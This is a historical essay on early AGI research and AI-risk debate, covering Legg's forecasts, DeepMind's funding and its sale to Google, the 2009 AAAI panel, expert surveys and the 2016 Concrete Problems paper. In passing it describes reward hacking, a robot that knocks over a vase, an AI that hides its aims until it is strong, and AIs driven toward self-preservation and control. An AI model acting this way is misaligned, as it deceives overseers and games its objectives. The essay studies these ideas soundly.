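Hutter himself helped to prove how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective". They described a reference machine on which a very short program produces a kind of hell, where an agent gets its normal rewards as long as it follows some fixed rule, but gets nothing ever again once it breaks the rule. If the rule is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. With a bad enough choice of machine,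 AIXI itself can score close to the minimum. It never recovers, because it would have to break the rule to discover that doing so carries no penalty.

Leike and Hutter regarded such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. That idea has lasted better than the formula. Even the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) adopted Legg's definition in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

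Legg wanted a test that people could run. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated short programs at random, used them as environments and averaged the results. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build AGI would have no reliable way to measure progress. By then Legg was at DeepMind, which soon began testing its programs on dozens of Atari video games.

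### The Halloween Scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a long talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. His last slide was titled "Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that the scenario began with three assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a kind of many-layered neural network. And neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

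Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable consequences. Legg ended the slide with the problem that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

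Wood considered two responses. Researchers could move from AGI to Friendly AI, which would be very hard to arrange across many countries, or people could hope that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. A reader commented that probably nobody could create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late.

Much of the scenario came true. Frontier, an American supercomputer, passed an exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) in 2022. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced the same year, was nearly as fast at AI work as the desktops Legg expected, though few desktops had one. Many groups gave promising neural networks far more computing power, and the networks became much more capable. Legg was also right about Friendly AI. In December 2020 the Institute, by then called MIRI, reported that its main recent line of research had largely failed.

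Legg was wrong about how the systems would work. Researchers abandoned deep belief networks for networks that were easier to train, and the most capable systems learned mainly by predicting text and owed little to new discoveries about the brain. The jump to superintelligence on a faster machine didn't happen either. Companies made models larger in steps and tested each one, which gave people more warning than he had allowed for in his slide.

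### Dates and odds

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the job of the cortex in an AGI. Al Fin thought the forecast was too optimistic, arguing that human intelligence "is not algorithmic".

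In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. The middle of his forecast had stayed the same since 2009, but in the interview he gave a long delay a higher probability. In 2009 he had put about a 5% chance on dates after 2036, and in the interview he put 10% on dates after 2050.

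Legg expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By 2019 separate programs could do most of these things. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in May 2022, about two and a half years after Legg's date. It had no hearing, but it was close to what he had described.

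The main forecast looks very good for one made in 2009, when few machine learning researchers would discuss human-level AI. If the people who announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026 were correct, Legg was about right. On a stricter definition, AGI has not yet arrived, but his median date is not until 2028. But a single success doesn't show that his method was sound, since he relied heavily on the growth of computing power and expected different algorithms.

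The interviewer also asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended on definitions, and that the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that nobody had a good estimate. He was describing how little he knew about one short period, though people have since quoted the range as a forecast that AI has a 5% to 50% chance of killing everyone. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He thought extreme suffering unlikely, because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

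Legg agreed with neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel about what to do. He called the problem of making AI provably friendly first "a chicken and egg issue". Nobody yet agreed on how a human-level AI would work, he argued, so abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. He expected the people who understood the first human-level machine to scale it up before it began improving itself. After that, progress might be very fast or impossible. He also worried about publicity. If mainstream researchers became alarmed late, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

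### The Summits and the first investors

The Singularity Institute held a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started it at Stanford University. It attracted a much wider range of speakers than the AGI conferences. Bostrom and the environmentalist Bill McKibben spoke at the first, and Goertzel, Omohundro, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google spoke at the second. AGI researchers could meet wealthy people there who already took superintelligence seriously.

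By 2010 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, designed video games, run his own games company and completed a doctorate on memory and imagination. They talked about building AGI, and Hassabis thought they could raise enough money faster as a company than through academic grants. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked on social projects.

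Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco that August. Legg presented his intelligence test in what Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) called the most interesting talk of the conference. Hassabis argued for using neuroscience as a guide to building AGI. They also wanted to meet Thiel, who was giving a party at his house.

Accounts of the party differ. Hassabis has said that he expected everyone else to pitch a company, so he talked to Thiel about chess, and suggested that the game works so well because a bishop and a knight are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel, a strong player, invited them back to explain their plan. In a 2021 article for *The New York Times*, Cade Metz wrote that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at the house. Both accounts can be true, but the Singularity Institute has a larger role in Metz's. Sam Altman, the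 head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky in 2023 with helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

Thiel's fund invested about $2.25 million, and DeepMind started in November 2010. According to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Thiel was attracted partly because AGI was such an unpopular idea. *Book review*, a LessWrong summary of Mallaby's history, reports that by late 2012 Thiel would not invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby's book is especially good evidence of how Hassabis remembers events, because it draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works.

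Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, became an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser to it because he was worried about the danger of AGI, which he had first learned about from the Singularity Institute. In a May 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He compared this to having a terminal disease, where the aim is to save your life rather than improve it a little.

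Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, that the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, "be they commercial or not". Tallinn knew of between two and five such groups. He expected important discoveries to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, a description that fitted DeepMind well. In later interviews he said that investing in AI companies let him keep an eye on them and argue for safety from the inside.

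Legg had proposed something similar before he founded DeepMind. In a blog post he wrote that the Institute seemed to be betting everything on one provably correct design, which he thought almost certain to fail. He wanted the Institute to become "a kind of AGI VC company" that backed several promising teams and dropped the ones that made no progress. General safety work would continue in the background. When one team got close to AGI, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe.

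This plan avoids the problem of studying a machine that nobody has imagined in detail. It depends on people recognising when a team is close, and on that team having enough of a lead to slow down. An investor in several teams could perhaps arrange this among them, but would have no control over a rival it didn't own.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind soon needed more money than its investors wanted to provide. At the end of 2013 it published a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. By then the largest technology companies were competing for the few people who understood deep learning. Elon Musk, another investor, helped interest Google by boasting about DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, and then tried to buy DeepMind himself.

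Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, a figure from tianpan.co's (2026) summary of Mallaby's book. Safety was a formal condition of the sale (TBPN Digest, *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'*, 2026). The founders asked Google to keep the technology out of military use and to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their work. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

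Facebook offered more money. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg wouldn't accept the conditions. Hassabis may well have had both reasons, but the sale was a choice about research in the first account and about safety in the second. It is also unclear why DeepMind refused Musk. *Book review* mentions conflicting reports about which offer would have left the company more independent, and suggests that Hassabis mainly wanted Google's computers.

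The safety board did not work as the founders had hoped. It met in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and those present included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Later that year both men backed OpenAI, a new laboratory intended partly as a counterweight to Google. Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to compete with it. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success. In February 2025 Google dropped its general promise not to build AI for weapons.

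### Whether it was a mistake to help

People who feared AGI had given money, contacts and a public platform to a company that became one of the leading builders of AGI. Legg and his colleagues had a serious defence, which was that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it was better for the people in the lead to care about the danger. According to Mallaby, Hassabis also hoped to gather the best scientists in a single secluded project, like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race to build AGI.

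Events support part of this defence. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto convinced most researchers of the power of deep learning, and Google hired its inventors the following year. The technology would have advanced quickly without DeepMind. The company also did useful safety research. In 2017 Legg worked with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI on an early version of the method companies now use to train AI models on human approval.

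Critics answer that DeepMind made the race worse even if it didn't invent the technology. It showed investors that a company could aim openly at AGI and be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its sale to Google gave Musk and Altman a reason to start OpenAI, and OpenAI's success with ChatGPT pushed Google to release its own models faster. *Book review* doubts Mallaby's suggestion that a race was inevitable, since rival countries have managed to limit nuclear weapons.

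A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe without a careful company. If one is founded, it has a 40% chance of reaching AGI first, and the risk would then be 10%. Otherwise a rival gets there first, and the extra competition has raised the rival's risk to *r*. The total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × *r*

Founding the company helps if *r* is below about 27% and does harm if it is higher. Nobody in 2010 could have estimated *r* with any confidence. The defence also depends on the careful company staying careful under competition, and recent evidence on that is mixed. In April 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety in which Legg and his co-authors warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In the same month, Fortune reported that Google had released the safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model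 weeks after the model, and quoted an expert who called the report "meager". Fortune later reported that British lawmakers had accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because one company could not slow down alone while others, including some in China, kept going. This weakens the original defence, since the founders had expected that leading the field would give them some control over its pace.

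Amodei had raised a related worry on the phone call in May 2011. Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". Ten years later Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which also aimed to build advanced AI more safely than its rivals. Tallinn led its first large investment round. He has since said he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another AI laboratory was also a form of proliferation.

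## How mainstream researchers answered, from the 2009 AAAI panel to 2016

Thiel and Tallinn put money into DeepMind when few AI researchers had discussed superintelligence in public. Mainstream researchers gave their first organised answer in 2009, through a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Most of its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and they wanted the public to hear this. By 2015 some of the same people were helping to make AI safety an ordinary research subject, though a narrower one than Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

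### The panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel in 2008 while president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the members to consider, among other things, the prospect of machines that matched or surpassed human abilities. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. Another member, Peter Stone, had co-authored a paper at the Memphis conference, but the list includes nobody from the Singularity Institute and no organisers of the AGI conferences.

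After months of emails and phone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But they also stressed that the biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused their experiments, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

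That August, the chairs summarised the discussions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). One group of members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on ways to control autonomous systems. The summary reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group thought that futurists and novelists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked nearer problems.

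The members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely the different versions were and what risks they carried. The group also suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

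The interim report doesn't contain that explanation. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to expect no intelligence explosion soon but little evidence about what would happen once machines could do AI research. It is also a little odd to reassure the public about an event before defining it, although a person can reasonably doubt every version of a vague claim.

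The other two groups considered nearer-term problems, and their suggestions still look sound. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and pass control smoothly to people. They worried about malware that might learn a great deal about its victims and then act in secret, about who should pay when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and about machines that appear to care for people but feel nothing.

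Some members were less sceptical than the summary suggested. David McAllester led the discussion of long-term control, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. When later asked about the report, McAllester said that many members had supported its wording, but that he personally would not dismiss an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting an automated receptionist to develop into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but he also admitted to mixed feelings.

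Newspaper coverage was more anxious. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a post by Strudelkugel on the technology site Slashdot, quoted *The New York Times* as reporting that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of control. The interim report recommends no such limits. In the *Times* article, Horvitz complained that "technologists are replacing religion", a reference to people like Kurzweil.

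### Three researchers and their reasons

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers had worked through a hard takeoff three years before the panel met. Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and went off to celebrate without turning it off. If it thought a million times faster than a person, then by noon on Monday it would have had

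72 hours × 1,000,000 ≈ 8,200 years

to decide what to do next. Kuipers wrote that on some days this possibility scared the daylights out of him. He didn't worry much in practice, because he thought the machine would more than likely have gone insane from boredom.

The idea that an AI would get bored is a weak reassurance, since nothing guarantees that it would. Yudkowsky had used a mind without boredom as his example of how a machine might differ from people. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, gave a better reason for doubt. He argued that intelligence depends on experimenting with the world and seeing what works, and that no amount of introspection can replace this. Kuipers's machine could think for 8,200 years over the weekend, but an experiment that takes a week would still be unfinished on Monday. Littman's argument is weaker for experiments on software, which a fast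 computer can run quickly.

Others relied on their experience of how hard AI was. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price argued in *The New York Times* that the brain proves intelligence is possible, so people should not stake their grandchildren's future on machines never surpassing it. Dechter (2013) replied the same week in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a machine learning group's blog, that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and felt that this made his pessimism about fast progress informed.

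People who build AI algorithms know very well which problems the current ones can't solve. That knowledge helps them predict the next year or two, but it is a poor guide to methods that are untried or have been tried only on small computers. Selman later listed deep learning among the advances the field did not foresee. Its basic ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had given up on them before computers and datasets became large enough to make them work.

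### Polls of the people building AGI

Researchers had been answering polls about machine intelligence for decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll by Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Four in five chose "more than 50 years" or "never".

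AGI researchers expected it much sooner. At AGI-09, the conference after Memphis, Ben Goertzel, his father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum questioned 21 participants, 17 of whom were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that their median dates for a machine that could pass as human in conversation were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Most thought $100 billion of extra funding would bring these dates forward by only a few years, though some copies of the form mistakenly gave the sum as $1 billion.

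Survey respondents also estimated how likely a "negative-to-humanity" outcome was if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that four of the 21 put it above 60% regardless of who built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. Several were more afraid of the AGI itself, and others of the people who would control it, a division similar to the one between Yudkowsky and Hibbard in 2003.

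Nearly a fifth of this group thought that success in their own field would probably turn out badly. But "negative-to-humanity" could cover mass unemployment as well as extinction, and 21 people are a very small sample. As AI Impacts points out, conference-goers who want to build AGI are also likely to expect it early. They are probably more optimistic about the results too, since someone who expected a disaster would have less reason to do the work. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, emphasises how strongly the participants disagreed about dates and the order of the milestones.

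### Alexander Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote there as XiXiDu, emailed researchers and published their answers from 2011 to 2013. Legg's estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" came from one of these exchanges. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Twenty of them gave complete forecasts of when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Of the 27 people who gave usable forecasts, AI Impacts classed ten as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers.

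Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". A note defined badly done AI as an AGI that could modify itself and was not provably non-dangerous. This was almost the same probability that Goertzel and the Singularity Institute had disagreed about in 2010.

Most of the answers were very low:

- Pat Hayes answered zero and called the whole idea ludicrous.
- Littman answered "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a number as small as you like.
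- Peter Bentley of University College London thought a pot plant more likely to take over the world.
- David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had long been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but AI's problems seemed so difficult that he wasn't worried yet.
- Michael Dyer thought machines were certain to end human dominance, and that people would survive only if their robot masters kept some of them around.

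Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the most detailed reply. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he replaced "human-level" with the ability to do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave machines a 50% chance of reaching this level by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, and a 90% chance of going far beyond it within five years of reaching it. But he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%. If superhuman machines have roughly an 80% chance of arriving, he must have thought the chance that they would then kill everybody was only about one in 8,000.

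LessWrong readers found this inconsistent. One defended Nilsson by suggesting that he had in mind machines that do jobs. A machine that supplies an office with paperclips fills orders and has no reason to make as many paperclips as possible. Disagreement about what kind of machine to expect is probably the main reason for the low estimates. Two people who agree on when AI will arrive can still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of thousands if one imagines better office software and the other imagines Omohundro's chess robot.

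The numbers were also rather casual. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman gave 2050 as his date for a 10% chance and joked that a famous problem in computer science would be solved the same year. He explained in the comments that he got the year from an old thought experiment in which he extrapolated improvements in algorithms for one hard logic problem. He had once run a similar survey, and thought such surveys revealed more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

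Kruel's wording probably also lowered the answers. When asked about extinction, several researchers replied about robots in films. Littman complained that after every demonstration people asked him whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Readers advised Kruel to define "human-level" better, which he did in the later questions in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop methods for training AI on human approval, and others urged him to make a better impression. Some readers were rude about the answers, and one researcher apparently concluded, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

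### The 2012–13 survey

Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a more systematic survey, partly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They avoided terms such as "AGI" and "singularity" and invented "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They sent the questions to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. One group had attended the two Oxford meetings of December 2012 and another consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, which allows a direct comparison of AGI researchers with the mainstream. The dates and the figures for superintelligence are medians, and the figures for outcomes are averages.

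| | Oxford AGI meetings | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72 of 111 | 29 of 100 |
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% chance | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% chance | 2065 | 2070 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that | 15% | 5% |
| Chance within 30 years after that | 90% | 50% |
| Extremely good for humanity in the long run | 28% | 20% |
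| On balance good | 25% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 8% |

The two groups gave similar dates but disagreed much more about what would follow. The AGI group gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% from the most-cited authors. The difference would make sense if the AGI group expected machines to go well beyond the human level. The AGI group, who wanted to build AGI, also thought existential catastrophe was three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. Most of the group did technical work, and only seven of the 111 had come for the meeting on risks alone, so the figure doesn't come mainly from specialists in AI risk.

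But Bostrom had hosted the AGI conference and given one of its main talks, on controlling a superintelligence, about ten days before the survey went out. The conference group knew who was asking and had just heard his case. By contrast, Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of the famous authors had never heard of them.

The low response among those authors is another problem, because people who find the question silly are less likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had been a main speaker at an earlier conference of Müller's, refused, saying that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". If the 71 authors who didn't reply had all answered 0% for catastrophe, the average for the whole hundred would fall from 8% to about 2%. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, 17 of them famous authors, and got only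 three more answers. Two came from famous authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's average, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Müller and Bostrom reported an 18% chance of existential catastrophe across all respondents, but 42% of the responses came from the AGI meetings. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the figure to 14%. The combined dates also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% level.

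The survey also asked which research approaches would contribute most. Respondents chose cognitive science (48%) more often than neural networks (about 40%) or large datasets (36%). At the time, deep learning was just starting to overtake its rivals. If the experts could not tell which method was about to succeed, their predicted dates deserve little trust. Müller and Bostrom themselves presented the survey as a measure of opinion, not a forecast.

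### From the textbook to Puerto Rico

Before any of these surveys appeared, the standard textbook had given the subject a few pages. Near the end of the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in late 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig list the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, along with risks such as unemployment and a loss of accountability. They explain that a machine may cause harm because its utility function is wrong or because its behaviour changes as it learns, and they cite both Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

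Russell and Norvig kept the idea that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. They left out the Institute's high estimate of the probability of disaster and its plans for building a superintelligence. As at the Memphis conference, the discussion of danger came after the technical material, so a student could learn to write a program that maximises a utility function hundreds of pages before reading why this might go wrong.

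Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) restored the whole argument, including the forecast that catastrophe was the default outcome. It left the date open, and its case did not depend on the kind of self-improving program the Institute had planned, because Bostrom also considered brain emulation and other routes. In May 2014, two months before the book appeared, Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in a newspaper article warning that creating AI might be the last big event in human history as well as the biggest. Elon Musk and Bill Gates soon recommended Bostrom's book, so concern about AI risk now had famous supporters, though most of them came from outside AI.

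Opinion inside the field was changing for a different reason. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the members of the 2009 panel saw no great urgency and found warnings from outsiders too alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically. Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that needed a description of the world, which robots could not supply because they could not really see or hear. Now all those older programs could use the output of a vision system directly.

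Selman still saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory. AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them.

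In 2014 Horvitz arranged for Stanford University to host a hundred-year series of studies on AI. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) proposed 18 topics, including the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would help. The 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that they were unlikely, but Horvitz now wrote that studies might show them to be infeasible or lead to ways of preventing them. He still expected delays in using AI, in medicine for example, to do more harm than the dangers people feared.

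In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tegmark had helped found, brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it published an open letter signed by thousands of people, including the founders of DeepMind and many academic researchers. Musk gave $10 million for research on the subject.

The letter called for AI that is "robust and beneficial" and mentioned potential pitfalls, but not extinction. People who thought catastrophe likely could sign it alongside people who wanted reliable software. The accompanying list of research priorities did discuss superintelligence, and compared research on the danger to insuring a house, which makes sense even if a fire is unlikely. The organisers argued that safety needed research straight away, but left out any claim about how probable a disaster was.

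Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery that the media had turned the letter into "doomsday scenarios". Polhemus (2015) reported that Littman, writing in *Live Science* the same month as the letter, called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". One of his arguments was that an intelligent machine must solve many problems that computer scientists believe no program can always solve quickly. But people manage the same problems with good approximate answers, and a machine could surpass them by finding better approximations.

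Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a closer comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Each comparison assumes an answer to whether researchers are already on the way to superintelligence.

Tom Dietterich, another member of the panel and by then the AAAI's president, rejected the image of an explosion. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) denied that researchers were handling "Smartonium", a material that would start a runaway reaction, like uranium, if enough of it came together in one place. Yet he and Horvitz accepted much of the worriers' reasoning. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) discussed a driverless car that is told to get to the airport as quickly as possible and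 might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. They treated fears of superintelligence as another case of people failing to tell a machine what they really wanted. Bostrom's paperclip argument describes the same failure in a superintelligence, which engineers might not be able to stop as they could a car.

Alexander answered the articles about unworried experts with a list of eminent researchers who thought superintelligence possible or dangerous, including Russell, McAllester, Hutter and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. Such a list can refute the claim that no expert is worried, but can't establish how many are. Sutton had told a Future of Life Institute conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". McAllester, like Goertzel, had expected the first AGIs to be safe and to provide a way to test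 ideas about friendliness. Alexander thought the sceptics' main points were that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be foolish, and that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both.

### Concrete problems

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They included Christiano and Amodei, who had suggested to Tallinn in 2011 that AI might not pose the danger he feared. The paper covered accidents, meaning harm caused by mistakes in a machine's design or training, and described five problems that researchers could study on existing systems.

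The first problem was how to stop a machine from doing damage that its goal doesn't penalise. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 for each minute it takes. Walking around a vase takes three minutes and scores 7, while knocking it over takes two and scores 8, so the robot knocks it over. The designers could subtract 5 points for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything in every house. If they instead penalise every change in the room, the robot may have a reason to stop a child from moving the vase.

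The other problems are:

- **Reward hacking.** The robot closes its eyes so that it never sees any mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can check only a small part of what the robot does.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot shouldn't learn about electricity by putting a wet mop in a socket.
- **Distributional shift.** A robot trained in an office may behave badly in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept mechanisms from earlier work on AI risk but set aside superintelligence, takeoff speed and extinction, on the grounds that discussing extreme scenarios often led to needless speculation. Its cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess is doing what Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box in 2011. Its robot that knocks over a vase shows the same indifference as the AI that destroys the Earth in Bostrom's example. A doctoral student could now publish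 on AI safety at an ordinary machine learning conference without taking a position on whether AI would kill everyone.

Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six, later called this the engineering approach. Researchers start with problems that present systems already have, or have in a mild form that will probably get worse, whereas in the philosophical approach they start with a very advanced system and consider what would follow. The engineering approach lets them test their ideas, which the Institute had rarely been able to do. But they can miss a failure that has no mild form, such as Yudkowsky's 2003 example of a selfish AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong.

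### Expert opinion after 2016

Larger surveys of machine learning researchers followed, with response rates of about 15 to 20%. Their forecasts were not very firm, as the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one, according to AI Impacts. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students about the arguments themselves. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the academic name for Omohundro's main idea) or knew only the term, while 21% knew it fairly well or well. Even so, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, so many accepted the conclusion without knowing the standard argument for it.

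Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible because someone can think that a 5% risk deserves serious work and that people who put it at 90% are exaggerating.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of the correlation may arise because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each participant a short text, by Russell, Bill Joy or others, and participants' opinions hardly changed after reading it. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and he recruited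 most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

Some of the most eminent people in machine learning had already given a much stronger warning. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built the Toronto network of 2012, and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Field, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it too, and in September 2026 he called on the leading AI companies to slow down.

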